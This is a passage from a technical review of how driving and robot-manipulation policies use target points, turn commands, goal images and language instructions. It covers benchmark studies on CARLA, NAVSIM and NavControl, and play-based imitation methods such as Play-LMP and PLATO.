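The first improvement came from revising the demonstrator so that it no longer reacts to things the learner can't observe, such as hidden pedestrians. This change is unrelated to target points. The experiments on target points start from 34.05.

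The researchers removed the late module and moved the target point to an earlier stage, where the decoder processes it alongside the scene features. The score rose to 40.70, the first failure became much rarer, and the planned path depended less on the point's exact position.

This change had some precedent. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) compared ways of producing a path in a planner that receives the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. A simple linear output scored 19.3 on average, against 16.4 and 15.2 for two recurrent modules that used the target point. However, scores varied a great deal between retrained copies, and the linear output did not score highest in every configuration.

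In the last step, Nguyen and colleagues gave the policy the previous, current and next target points. They also made it switch to a new point sooner, because a point two or three metres ahead gives almost no information about where the route goes. The gain on Longest6 v2, from 40.70 to 42.13, is smaller than the spread between training runs, but the gain on Bench2Drive is clearer.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried supplying more points in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*. They gave TransFuser++ the next two points instead of one, and its driving score fell from 85 to 82. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that extra points help only if they enter the network in the right place. Both results are consistent with this, but the two experiments used different data and tests, and *LEAD* got its gains by adding points after removing the late module.

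The changes made most kinds of infraction less frequent but route deviations more frequent. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the car no longer snapped back to the target points after leaving its route. This supports Jaeger's account of the original 84%, because the car recovered less often when the pull towards the points weakened. The new policy had not learned another way to return to its route, and the recordings contained no examples of a car that had lost its route.

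The final version of the policy showed a similar tradeoff on a harder test, with routes averaging 12.4 km in a town kept out of the training data. Its route completion was lower than that of TransFuser++ (39.7% compared with 50.2%), but its driving score, adjusted so that stopping early brings no advantage, was higher (4.04 compared with 2.12). The final version also had more training data and additional sensors, so these differences can't all be attributed to the target points.

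### Markers that move between training and testing

A policy that relies on the target point's usual position should drive worse when the point appears somewhere else. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive places the point differently in training and testing. In the training recordings, the point moved smoothly and stayed close ahead of the car (median 4.94 m). During the test, the planner used a much sparser version of the route. For UniAD, the median distance was 64.6 m, the point jumped ahead by tens of metres at a time, and in 13.7% of frames it was behind the car.

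Before correcting this, the researchers had to deal with a problem in Bench2Drive's standard controller, which converts the paths output by UniAD and VAD into steering. The controller also calculates the angle to the target point, and it uses that angle instead of the model's whenever the target-point angle is smaller or the car is far off its path. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames. The test software therefore contained the same shortcut that Jaeger and colleagues had found in trained networks, steering toward the target point.

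On a set of ten routes, UniAD's driving score dropped from 53.42 to 19.76 when the controller used only the model's own steering. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. For comparison, the researchers tested a car that used no sensor data, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered only toward the target point. It scored 48.57 under the standard controller.

With the controller corrected, the researchers changed the planner so that target points appeared at about the distance seen in training. UniAD's score rose from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32. They took the new spacing from the training data and did not tune it to improve the scores.

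Ten routes are too few to show how much of Bench2Drive's ranking would change. UniAD's success rate rose from 0% to 10%, a difference of one route, and VAD's stayed at 30%. The correction was also incomplete for VAD. Afterwards, the target point was behind the car in 12.7% of frames, up from 0.6%, because the car had left its intended path.

It is also unclear whether the coordinates caused the improvement. The planner takes the turn command from the same place on the route as the target point, so when the point is 60 m ahead, the command comes 60 m early. UniAD and VAD both use commands, so some or all of the improvement may come from better-timed commands. Where the command came also affected the cars that drove off a straight road when told to turn.

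### What a completed route measures

A high completion rate shows that the car mostly took the correct roads. If the same policy completes much less of the route without its target points, we also know that it used them in some way. But the completion rate can't show whether the car took those roads because they were on the route or because the next marker was there.

On ordinary routes the two explanations predict nearly the same driving. Jaeger and colleagues found that their final model steered to the same side as the target point 92% of the time when it was turning. The figure for the demonstrator was 93%, so the model's figure is not strong evidence of a shortcut. A driver following the route correctly will usually steer towards the next point on it.

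Completion can also improve without better driving. When Jaeger and colleagues repeated their comparison with AIM, a simpler policy that uses only a camera, replacing turn commands with target points raised completion from 50% to 86%. The driving score went from 27 to 26. The car drove much further, but the additional infractions cancelled the gain. (This can happen even if infractions per kilometre stay constant, because the penalty accumulates over the trip.)

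Low route completion also doesn't show that a policy has misunderstood where to go. A car might take every turn as commanded and then drift onto the sidewalk. On short routes, completion is of little use for measuring either navigation or the ability to stay on the road. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) leaves it out because cars nearly always finish the test's routes, which average 219 m.

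Testing whether a policy follows the route or steers at the marker requires cases where the two call for different actions, such as when the target point is around a corner or inside an obstacle. The older policies steered at the point in such cases. The policy in *LEAD* is less sensitive to the point's exact position, as expected if it used the point more as information about the route. However, the rise in deviations shows that it can't reliably get back to that route.

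Another approach is to remove the lane geometry. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one driving model to accept either two target points or a command in words, such as "turn right", alternating between them at random. On Bench2Drive it scored 85.07 with the points and 86.08 with the words, a difference within the variation between training runs. The model evidently didn't need the points to stay in its lane. But the routes are only about 150 m long, which gives the car little time to drift, and the training included views shifted by up to 1.5 m and rotated by up to 20°, considerably more than in Jaeger's experiment.

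Renz and colleagues also ran a swap test with instructions to change speed, switch lanes or drive towards a particular object. They checked the planned path without executing it, since following some of the instructions would have caused a crash. A model trained only on CARLA's standard commands planned a suitable path about a quarter of the time. After training on several alternative instructions per scene, each with a matching path, the model succeeded 73% of the time.

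## Turn commands in recorded human driving: how often they are obeyed

Most of the driving tests so far took place in CARLA, where a planner can send a car back to the same junction with a different command. Recordings of people driving on real roads don't allow this. Researchers usually work out the command afterwards from the road the driver took, as Hawke's team did, so each scene has only one command.

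### What NAVSIM measures

Much of the recent work on this problem uses NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests driving models on camera and laser-scanner recordings from real streets. A model sees one moment of a drive and the preceding 1.5 seconds, then plans a path for the next four seconds. The software simulates a car following this path, which the model cannot correct along the way. The other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the simulated car does, so *NAVSIM* (2024) calls the simulation non-reactive.

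The result is the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

PDM = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits an object such as a traffic cone. DAC is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. TTC is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds away from a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. EP measures progress along the centre of the route, as a fraction of the progress the rule-based planner could safely make. Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100.

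In *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) removed scenes as too easy if a car that held its speed and direction would score above 80. On the remaining training scenes, such a car averages 22.4 and the human drivers average 94.9. A good score therefore requires more than holding speed and direction, but not much attention to the route.

Progress is the only part of the score that depends on where the car is supposed to go. A car that drives safely and comfortably down the wrong road can lose at most 5/12 of its score. If it reaches the junction halfway through its planned path and gets half of the available progress points, it scores (5 + 2.5 + 2)/12, or about 79 out of 100. The score also does not penalize driving against the traffic, although the software records this separately.

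### A command read off the map

NAVSIM chooses each command by finding the point 20 m ahead on the centre line of the route. If that point is more than 2 m to the left of the car, the command is "left", and if it is more than 2 m to the right, the command is "right". Otherwise the command is "straight", or "unknown" if the map has no route. Dauner and colleagues point out that this rule does not depend on obstacles or on how the driver steered.

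Such a label is weaker evidence of a driver's purpose than a button press. Over 20 m, a bend of radius R shifts the road sideways by about 20²/(2R) metres, which exceeds 2 m when R is below 100 m. A bend in a country road can therefore produce the command "left" with no junction nearby. On a straight approach to a real left turn, the command stays "straight" until the turn is less than 20 m away, which at 36 km/h gives two seconds' notice.

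*Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues) shows two scenes where the command label is misleading. In one, a car goes straight on at a roundabout, but the command becomes "left" because following the curve moves the car far enough sideways. In the other, a driver changes lanes early to prepare for a distant turn while the command is still to go forward, so a network trained on this scene is given a sideways movement that doesn't match its command.

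In *PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers inspected 500 scenes and found that some lane changes were labelled "left" or "right" and others were not. The same two labels also cover turns and sharp curves. The common factor in these labels is the position of the road 20 m ahead, so a network that learned them perfectly would have learned a rough geometric cue.

One way to avoid the problem is to record instructions before anyone knows the outcome. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) collected instructions spoken during the drive. At junctions, it tests a model by freezing the camera images and the car's motion history at 15, 5 and 0 m from the stop line and requesting every legal manoeuvre.

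### TransFuser without its commands

Hua and colleagues tested how much the NAVSIM score depends on the command. With the correct commands, the NAVSIM version of TransFuser scored 84.0. It scored 84.4 with no command and 84.7 with random commands. Setting the command to "left", "right" or "forward" in every scene gave 84.3, 84.4 and 84.2.

What these numbers mean depends on when the researchers changed the commands, which the paper doesn't state outright. It says all the results were obtained under "identical training parameters", which suggests that the researchers trained a separate network for each row.

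If so, the five altered versions amount to the same experiment. A command that is always "left" or chosen at random carries no information, so each network had to learn to drive without it. These networks scored between 84.2 and 84.7, just above the original network's 84.0. This would mean the command is not needed to do as well on this test, though a network trained with correct commands might still use them.

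If the researchers instead changed the commands only when testing a trained network, the result would be direct evidence about that network, but it would still have two possible explanations. The network might have planned the same path whatever the command, or it might have planned different paths that received nearly the same PDM score.

A second experiment in the paper is clearer because it used the released TransFuser network and changed the command only at test time. At an open junction where the human driver had turned right, the network did not follow the commands "go forward" or "turn left". At a roundabout where the driver had gone left, the command "turn right" made it plan a path to the right, against the traffic. With the command "unknown", the paths in both scenes were about as good as with the correct command.

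The same trained network could do without its command in both scenes, yet at the roundabout it followed a wrong command and planned a path into oncoming traffic. Two scenes can't show how often either happens, but the roundabout shows that the network does not ignore its command altogether. A person told to turn right at a roundabout would go round it in the usual direction and leave at the appropriate exit. The planned path looks more like a response to "right" as a steering direction.

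A learner could probably infer most of the commands from the scene. NAVSIM's rule outputs "left" only when the road or the turn is less than 20 m away, and by then the car's lane, speed and braking often show what the driver is about to do.

### More detailed directions

Hua and colleagues conclude that a single word gives too little information about the route, so they replace it with two inputs. The first is a series of points along the centre of the road for the next 40 m, with noise added to imitate positioning errors. The second is text like a navigation app's, giving the current manoeuvre, its distance and duration, and the manoeuvre after that.

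With both inputs, TransFuser's score rose from 84.0 to 85.5. The researchers also built a language-based model of their own and varied its inputs:

| Route information | PDM score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9 |
| Turn command | 86.1 |
| Navigation text | 86.4 |
| Two points, 20 m apart | 86.4 |
| Two points and text | 87.6 |
| Four points, 10 m apart | 87.7 |
| Four points and text | 88.2 |
| Eight points, 5 m apart | 87.2 |
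| Eight points and text | 87.6 |

The turn command added 0.2 points, and the best combination added 2.3. The larger gain may have come from points on the centre line showing the model where the road is, rather than from the model understanding its route better. Showing the road this way accounted for a large part of the benefit of target points in CARLA. For TransFuser, the share of scenes in which the car stayed on drivable ground rose from 92.8% to 94.5%, and knowing the shape of the road would help with that even where there is only one way to go.

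The text may contain information about the driver's speed that a real navigation app could not have, because the researchers calculated the duration of the current manoeuvre partly from the path the human driver went on to take. They also scored every model only on the route the driver had taken, so the gains don't show what the model would do if the directions changed.

### Every feasible command at the same junction

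Wu, Steiner and colleagues, in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, changed the commands. They searched NAVSIM for scenes in which the car would reach a junction within about two seconds, and used the map to find every direction it could take there, counting a heading change of more than 30° as a turn. The resulting dataset, NavControl, has 14,918 scenes and 34,268 scene-command pairs. They reserve 1,512 of the scenes, with 3,531 pairs, for testing.

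Each model receives the same recording once for every feasible command. Compliance is 1 if the planned path ends on a lane of the commanded route, and 0 otherwise. For each command, compliance is multiplied by the PDM score, recalculated for the commanded route, so a safe path that ends off that route scores 0. Controllability is the average of these products over the commands.

The released TransFuser network complied with 67.5% of commands. Hydra-MDP, which chooses among 4,096 stored paths by predicting how each would score, complied with 69.6%. Its average PDM score in these tests was 91.4, which gives no sign that the car was heading for the wrong place almost a third of the time.

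These percentages include the original commands, which are the easy ones. A policy that always took the human driver's route would comply with at least 1,512 of the 3,531 commands, or 43%, without using the command. A car that stops short of the junction presumably complies with every command there, since all the routes share the approach road. TransFuser's 67.5% is well above 43%, so the commands probably affect its route.

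One can estimate compliance with the alternative commands alone by assuming a compliance rate for the original ones. On NAVSIM's ordinary test set, a model by Wu and colleagues complied 98% of the time. If TransFuser and Hydra-MDP also complied with 98% of the original commands at these junctions, they complied with only about 45% and 48% of the alternatives. These estimates are rough, and assuming 90% compliance with the original commands would raise them to 51% and 54%.

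Wu and colleagues describe the remaining commands as ignored, which is a stronger claim than their measure supports, because a path can bend towards the commanded road and still end outside its lanes. Some of the alternative commands also come late. With two seconds to go, the driver may already have moved into the lane for a right turn and slowed down, and a careful driver who then heard "turn left" might well still turn right.

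### Training on turns that nobody took

NavControl also has a training set of 13,406 scenes with 30,737 commands. No human driver demonstrated the alternative turns, so for each alternative command the researchers treated the stored path with the highest controllability score as the expert's. Earlier work in CARLA similarly used a teacher network to supply a target for every command in every scene. NavControl uses the map and the scoring rule instead.

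The researchers trained four models with and without these scenes. One is their own, NaviHydra, which extends Hydra-MDP and learns to predict whether each stored path follows the command. SSR is a planner that uses only cameras.

| Model | Compliance | PDM score | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8 → 70.2 | 68.8 → 61.8 | 49.9 → 48.6 |
| TransFuser | 67.5 → 81.5 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 59.4 → 62.6 |
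| Hydra-MDP | 69.6 → 74.8 | 91.4 → 88.3 | 63.8 → 66.5 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9 → 87.6 | 91.4 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 77.5 |

Compliance rose in all four, so the original networks had evidently failed to follow many commands that the same designs could learn to obey. As in the CARLA experiment with the teacher network, the scene no longer revealed the command.

The PDM score fell in every case. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of turning, which leaves less room for error than driving straight. That is plausible, since the retrained cars attempt turns that they previously skipped. TransFuser, however, learned which road to take much better than how to drive it. Its compliance rose by 14 points, but its controllability rose by only 3.2, and its collision subscore dropped sharply, from 96.7 to 88.8.

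An experiment with NaviHydra shows that the ordinary benchmark barely detects whether a model obeys commands. Removing the part of the training objective that rewards predicting compliance lowered the ordinary PDM score only from 92.7 to 92.1, but it lowered controllability on NavControl from 77.5 to 55.8. (The PDM scores are for a version with cameras and a laser scanner, and the controllability scores are for a version with cameras only.) Compliance on the ordinary test set also hardly changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, because the only command in each scene was the one the driver had carried out.

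### Choosing the road and driving down it

*PlanContext* applies a stricter swap test to 23 published models. Li and colleagues sorted 9,561 combinations of NAVSIM scene and altered command by what a sensible driver would do. In 334 of them, the car should follow the new command because it can reach the new road within two seconds and hasn't yet committed to the old one. In others, it should wait because the turn is still too far ahead, or carry on because there is no such road or it has already passed the junction.

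To succeed where it should turn, a model must plan the original route under the original command and the new route under the new one. On the new route, the car's whole outline must stay within the permitted road at all eight planned positions, and the path must pass NAVSIM's safety checks.

The average success rate was 10.0%. The best model, OneVL, reached 22.5%, TransFuser reached 13.8%, and three models never succeeded. The models responded to the new command more often than they succeeded. Across all models, 44.9% of the paths planned under the new command ended closer to the new road than to the old one, but only about a quarter of those were also safe and within the road. In most failures, the model didn't choose the new road, but in many others it chose the new road and then cut a corner or hit something.

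The 44.9% figure is close to the estimated 45% for TransFuser on the NavControl alternatives. The match may be partly luck, since the two tests define success differently and cover different models, but in both, models choose a newly commanded road about half the time.

Results from a model called StateMLP show that following commands isn't sufficient either. StateMLP plans from the car's own motion and the command, with no input about the road, so the command can only be a cue to steer. It succeeded in 15.6% of cases where it should have turned, slightly more often than TransFuser, but in only 8.7% of cases where it should have waited or carried on, compared with 53.0% for TransFuser.

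The models with visual input do much better at this than the CARLA networks that drove off a straight road when given a turn command. Where the map had no road in the requested direction, 92.5% of their paths stayed on a reasonable course, and 73.3% of cases passed all the checks. Success dropped to 35.0% when the car had already committed to another road. However, some models respond to neither kind of request. DynVLA passed 64.5% of the cases where it should wait or carry on but none where it should turn, as expected if commands had little useful effect on it.

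Models with higher ordinary scores tended to respond worse to changed commands. On the same scenes, the rank correlation between the PDM score under the original command and the combined score for changed commands was −0.54. Every model with an ordinary score above 85 succeeded in at most 1.8% of the cases where it should have turned. Li and colleagues do not establish why. Training aimed at the PDM score may teach a model to predict from the scene which path will score well, and in NAVSIM's training data that path nearly always agrees with the original command.

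Commands to change lanes succeeded only 0.45% of the time. The inconsistent labels are one likely cause, since a network trained on data that uses "left" for turns, bends and some lane changes has little basis for inferring which one a driver wants.

### Instructions in words

Driving models that accept ordinary language could in principle avoid the ambiguity, because "change to the left lane" and "turn left at the junction" are different sentences. But each recorded drive still has only one path and one matching instruction, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Cartender* (2026).

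They tested three released models by giving each two feasible instructions in the same scene and counting a success only if the model fulfilled both. SimLingo succeeded in 50.0% of pairs, Qwen-Drive in 21.1% and LMDrive in 3.2%, but these figures can't be used to rank the models because they ran on different data. Under the original instructions, LMDrive's planned positions were on average only 0.2 m from the recorded ones, so closely matching recorded driving is weak evidence that the instruction controls the plan. Deleting the instruction moved Qwen-Drive's planned path by an average of 6 cm, though they had added the instruction input to that model themselves.

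Their remedy resembles NavControl but uses richer instructions. A vision-language model looks at a recorded scene and proposes other actions the driver could have taken, each with an instruction. A program turns the proposals into paths and discards those that break rules on motion and comfort. The resulting model fulfilled both instructions in 57.0% of pairs, compared with 23.7% for a model that imitated only the recorded driving. It carried out impossible instructions in 14.2% of cases, compared with 53.4%. An automated rating of its driving rose from 6.32 to 7.10, so better control did not reduce driving quality here. Some of the improvement came from other changes, including a component that estimates whether the scene permits the instruction and weakens the instruction's influence if it doesn't.

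Planning a suitable path is still easier than driving it. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simulation by giving them two opposite but feasible instructions from the same starting point. In the CARLA simulator, 93.2% of successful runs had no matching success under the opposite instruction. Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's driving model, had a perfect safety score in reconstructed real scenes but never completed both instructions of a pair. Some tasks are hard, such as parking in a particular numbered space, so a model may complete only one instruction because the other is too difficult. But it could also do so by ignoring the instructions and, for example, always turning left.

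SimLingo's lane changes show a gap between planning and driving. Its developers had reported 83% success by checking the planned path. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDriveVLA*, had it drive in CARLA with no other traffic and every light green, and gave it instructions in words. It made 84% of left turns and 80% of right turns but completed none of the lane changes. In the same test, three other models that take fixed commands each made at least 92% of their turns but completed between 21% and 61% of lane changes. The scoring was strict, since after one failure all later manoeuvres on that route also counted as failed.

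## Goal images taken from robot play

Driving recordings usually contain one route per junction, so a network can often guess the command from the scene. Robot researchers record many purposes in one scene by letting a person play. For *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) had an operator in virtual reality steer a simulated robot arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. Nobody assigned tasks or reset the desk between them. In one stretch, the operator picks up the block, uses it to push the door, drops it in the cabinet and then drops it off the table. The researchers recorded about seven hours of play at 30 steps per second.

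Any short window of the recording shows how to get from its first frame to its last, so the last frame can serve as the goal. The recording has no labels for what the operator wanted at any moment.

### A goal for every window

The simpler of the paper's two methods is Play-GCBC, short for play-supervised goal-conditioned behavioural cloning. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick a random window of κ steps, about one second long.
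2. Take the window's last camera image as the goal and convert it into a list of numbers, s_g, with an image network.
3. At each step t of the window, give the policy the current state s_t and the goal s_g. The policy outputs a probability for each possible action.
4. Adjust the policy and the image network to reduce −(1/κ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, s_g), which is small when the policy gave the operator's actions a high probability.

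At test time, a user supplies only a picture of the desired result as the goal, without the arm's joint positions, which a user would rarely know in advance.

This is hindsight relabelling, which replaces the operator's intended goal with the outcome. Lynch and colleagues describe play as a series of deliberate acts. The operator imagines a state, such as a ball in a cup, then chooses a way to bring it about and carries it out. The state reached is therefore often close to the one intended. The two differ when the operator fumbles, but a more common problem is that the window ends in the middle of an act. A one-second window may cover only the hand's movement towards a drawer, so that the last frame shows the hand in mid-air and the drawer still closed. The recorded actions still correctly demonstrate how to reach that frame.

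Training on play also strongly favors a policy that uses its goal, because the scene alone predicts the next action poorly. From nearly the same view of the desk, the operator opens the drawer on one occasion and presses a button on another. Lynch and colleagues measured this variety by counting the distinct arrangements of door, drawer, buttons and block in the data. In the same recording time, play covered 4.2 times as many arrangements as demonstrations of 18 set tasks did, and 14.4 times as many as random movement.

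But a policy that has reason to use the goal may still have no reason to model intent. When the goal is only a second away, a policy can do well by learning which movement turns the current image into the goal image, and that depends on the arm and the desk, not on who is operating the arm. The goal image may also show where the gripper ended up, and a policy could then steer towards that spot, much as the CARLA cars steered towards their target points.

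### Several ways to the same picture

A goal image specifies what to reach but not how. An operator can place, toss or bounce the ball into the cup, and the last frame may look the same in all three cases. The ambiguity from the fork in the road therefore remains on a smaller scale. The goal image determines whether the arm goes to the drawer or the button, but not whether it takes the handle from above or below. Play-GCBC needn't average the two grips, because its output distribution can have several peaks, but in principle it can switch from one grip to the other halfway through the movement.

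The second method, Play-LMP (latent motor plans), adds a plan z, a list of numbers that stands for the way the operator chose. It has three parts:

- The plan recogniser sees the whole window τ and outputs a distribution over plans, q(z | τ).
- The plan proposer sees only the window's first state s_c and its goal, and outputs its own distribution, p(z | s_c, s_g).
- The decoder is the policy itself. It receives the current state, the goal and a plan, and outputs action probabilities π(aₜ | sₜ, s_g, z).

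All three train together to minimise

−(1/κ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, s_g, z) + β · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z | s_c, s_g))

During training, the plan comes from the recogniser, which takes the complete window as input. The first term rewards plans that help the decoder reproduce the operator's actions. The second penalises plans to which the proposer gives low probability, and trains the proposer to spread its probability over all the methods operators used. At test time there is no finished movement to recognise, so the system draws a plan from the proposer, follows it for about a second and then draws another.

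The decoder may ignore the plan. The penalty is zero if the recogniser puts into z only what the proposer could have predicted, and a capable decoder can predict many actions without a plan, since the movement so far often shows which grip is under way. Lynch and colleagues avoided this by setting the penalty's weight β below 1.

A simple calculation suggests that β has to be far below 1. Suppose operators reach a goal in two ways, equally often. A plan that identifies which way was used can reduce the decoder's loss by at most one bit over the whole window, and it adds at least one bit to the penalty. The formula averages the decoder's loss over the κ steps but not the penalty. With 32 steps, the reduction is at most 1/32 of a bit, so including the plan lowers the total loss only if β is below about 0.03. A follow-up system from the same group used 0.01.

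A low β also has a drawback, because the recogniser can then put details into the plan that the proposer cannot predict. The decoder learns to rely on those details, but at test time it has only the proposer's rougher predictions.

### Eighteen tasks and one policy

The test consisted of 18 tasks at the same desk, such as opening the drawer, pressing each button and putting the block on a shelf. For each trial, the researchers set the desk to the start of a held-out demonstration and gave the policy the demonstration's final state as its goal. For comparison, they trained 18 ordinary behaviour-cloning policies, each on 100 demonstrations of its own task, using about 90 minutes of recordings in total.

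When the policies received exact object positions instead of camera images, Play-LMP succeeded in 85.5% of trials and the 18 specialists averaged 70.3%. The play policy had up to three hours of data, twice as much as the specialists combined. With only 30 minutes of play, a third of the specialists' total, it reached 71.8%, about the same as their average. Play-LMP also scored higher on average than Play-GCBC, both with object positions and with images, so the plan variable helped here. On individual tasks, it beat the baselines by up to 50 percentage points.

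These trials come close to a swap test, since one policy in one room has to do 18 different tasks depending on the goal it receives. A policy that ignored the goal could press the right one of three buttons only by chance. The starting scene does give some information about the task, because a drawer-closing trial has to start with the drawer open. The goals are also all of kinds found in the play data. Lynch and colleagues expect the policy to handle only start-goal pairs close to those in that data, and they left new objects and rooms to later work.

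The policies trained on play sometimes tried again after failing, which the single-task policies did not do. In one trial, Play-LMP made three attempts to close the sliding door. Play data offer a simpler explanation than purpose for this persistence, because they include operators dropping things and picking them up again. Researchers usually discard such recoveries from demonstrations. As long as the door is open and the goal image shows it closed, the policy can use movements it has seen lead from one state to the other.

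Lynch and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that Play-LMP discovers tasks without task labels. They ran 512 random windows and a set of task demonstrations through the plan recogniser and plotted the plans in two dimensions. Plans for handling the drawer lay in one region and plans for pressing buttons in another.

This is weak evidence that the plans represent aims. The recogniser receives the whole window, and windows in which the arm works at the drawer have similar arm positions, paths and camera views. Plans that recorded only where the arm was would form the same groups. A better test would compare windows with similar movements but different purposes, such as reaching past the block to a button and reaching for the block. The picture also shows only the recogniser's plans, while the robot acts on the proposer's.

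### Goals that fall in the middle of a reach

Belkhale and Sadigh (2022), in *PLATO*, object that the last frame of a short window often doesn't show what the operator was trying to achieve. If the window covers only the reach towards a block, the block hasn't moved, and the goal image differs from the first frame only in the arm's position. If the window contains the end of a push and the beginning of a lift, the goal image comes from the lift, although most of the actions served the push. Longer windows make the first error rarer but the second more common.

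To fix this, they cut the recording wherever the gripper touches or releases an object. The goal is the state of the objects after the contact ends, and the policy receives it during both the contact and the preceding reach. When the arm reaches for a block, for example, the goal already shows the block after it has been moved. The latent variable encodes only the contact phase, and the proposer's input includes the objects but not the arm.

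With play data from a person, PLATO averaged a 71% success rate on seven tasks in a two-dimensional block world, compared with 45% for Play-LMP and 40% for Play-GCBC. In a three-dimensional room, PLATO succeeded every time at both drawer tasks, while the older methods ranged from 22% to 87%. Neither older method learned to close the cabinet door.

The better goals alone explain little of this gain. A variant, PLATO-R, keeps them but also gives the proposer the arm's starting position. In the block world, with play generated by a program, it averaged 58%, barely above Play-LMP's 55%, while the full method reached 83%. Belkhale and Sadigh suspect that the proposer relies too heavily on the arm's position, which at test time soon differs from anything in the recordings. If so, much of the gain came from removing a misleading input, and the better goals helped mainly in combination with that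 change.

A program generated most of their data by choosing at random among hand-written movements such as pushes and lifts, so this data was also not play in the original sense. The exception was one block-world experiment with a single human player, who had seen the test tasks and tried to practise them equally.

Belkhale and Sadigh's experiments also show that using a plan can lower the success rate. Play-GCBC succeeded at rotating a mug 80% of the time and Play-LMP 57%, although Play-LMP was better at lifting it, by 63% to 16%. They speculate that the Play-LMP decoder relied too much on the plan and performed worse when the proposer could supply only an approximate one.

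They also plotted the plan space for the block world. The tasks overlapped in Play-LMP's plot and separated much better in PLATO's, though pushes and pulls still overlapped considerably because both slide the block along the ground. Grouping by movement would explain both that overlap and the drawer and button regions in the original plot.

### Captions for ten thousand clips

Goal images are awkward to use outside a simulator because the user has to supply a picture of a result that doesn't exist yet. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) added language instructions to the same seven hours of play. They showed untrained annotators clips of one to two seconds and asked what instruction would take the robot from the first frame to the last. The answers included "open the drawer", "reach for the green button" and "do nothing".

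An annotator can therefore recover some of what the last frame leaves out. If that frame shows a hand near a button, the hand could be reaching for the button or moving past it, but a person watching the clip can often tell which. The researchers told the annotators to describe only the main actions and to think of the instructions they would give another person. The descriptions still come from someone who watched the outcome rather than from the operator.

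One policy then learns from both kinds of goal. An image network and a text network each convert their input into a list of 32 numbers in the same format, and the policy receives the goal only as that list. Each training step combines a batch of windows with image goals and a batch with captions. The policy can therefore learn most of its movements from uncaptioned play, while the text network learns from the captions which goals the words describe.

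Lynch and Sermanet captioned about 10,000 of roughly 10 million windows, or 0.1%. This percentage understates the amount of annotation because the windows overlap heavily. Ten thousand clips of one to two seconds total three to five and a half hours of video, compared with seven hours of play. Even allowing for overlap among the clips, the annotators probably saw a third to a half of the recording.

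The table gives success rates for policies working from camera images. The last column covers 925 sequences of four consecutive tasks.

| Training data | Goal at test time | 18 single tasks | Four-task sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned task demonstrations | Text | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Play, cut to the same length, with captions | Text | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| Play without captions | Image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
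| Play with captions | Text | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| Play with captions, pretrained language model | Text | 74.1% | 61.8% |

The policy did as well with text as with goal images, within the variation between training runs. A caption contains much less detail than a picture, so the policy evidently didn't need to see the exact end state, including the arm, to carry out these tasks. This counts against the idea that the policy just steers to where the gripper appears in the goal image, at least when it works from text.

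The sequences are a better test of whether the instruction controls the arm. After the arm opens the drawer, the next instruction might concern a button, the door or the block, and the scene doesn't show which.

Another of their experiments happens to show how well a policy does without a usable instruction. They gave the policies instructions in 16 languages that shared no vocabulary with the training captions. The policy without a pretrained language model could not understand these, and received unfamiliar word fragments as random numbers. It still succeeded 27.9% of the time, while a policy that moved at random never did, probably because the starting scene gives away part of the task, as with the open drawer. If so, the instruction was unnecessary in roughly a quarter of the trials, and the rest of the 68.6% success rate depended on it. The version built on a multilingual language model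 reached 56.0% in the same test. It could connect a foreign sentence to a familiar English one, but Lynch and Sermanet stress that this only adds new ways to ask for behaviour the policy had already learned.

In *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022) tried the method on CALVIN, a robot benchmark with several coloured blocks. The policy mostly learned to operate fixed things such as buttons, and it failed with the blocks. A button is always in the same place, so the policy can press it by using the instruction to trigger a stored movement. The blocks move around, and the instructions for them may differ by only one colour word. Mees and colleagues added a gripper camera and had the policy output movements relative to it, so that the network would not have to memorise every location. They also trained the network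 to match each instruction with the video it described.

### A policy made to order for each goal

There are too many possible goal images to give each its own branch, as Codevilla did with turn commands. *Hyper-GoalNet* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect by generating a branch when it's needed. A hypernetwork takes the current image and the goal image and outputs the weights of a second, smaller network, which controls the arm from the camera image and joint positions. The second network doesn't receive the goal as an input, but the goal shapes how it processes those observations through its weights.

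Two further training terms shape the embedding, the list of numbers the system computes from each image. One rewards embeddings that let a model predict the next state after an action. The other penalises any step of a demonstration that doesn't bring the arm closer to the goal, measured as the distance between the current and goal embeddings.

On simulated tasks such as threading and assembling parts, Hyper-GoalNet succeeded in 52% of trials on average. C-BeT, an earlier method that feeds the goal to an ordinary network, reached 32%, and Play-GCBC's basic design and Play-LMP both scored 0%. On a real robot arm, with 15 trials of each of four tasks, Hyper-GoalNet succeeded in 58 of 60 trials and C-BeT in 21.

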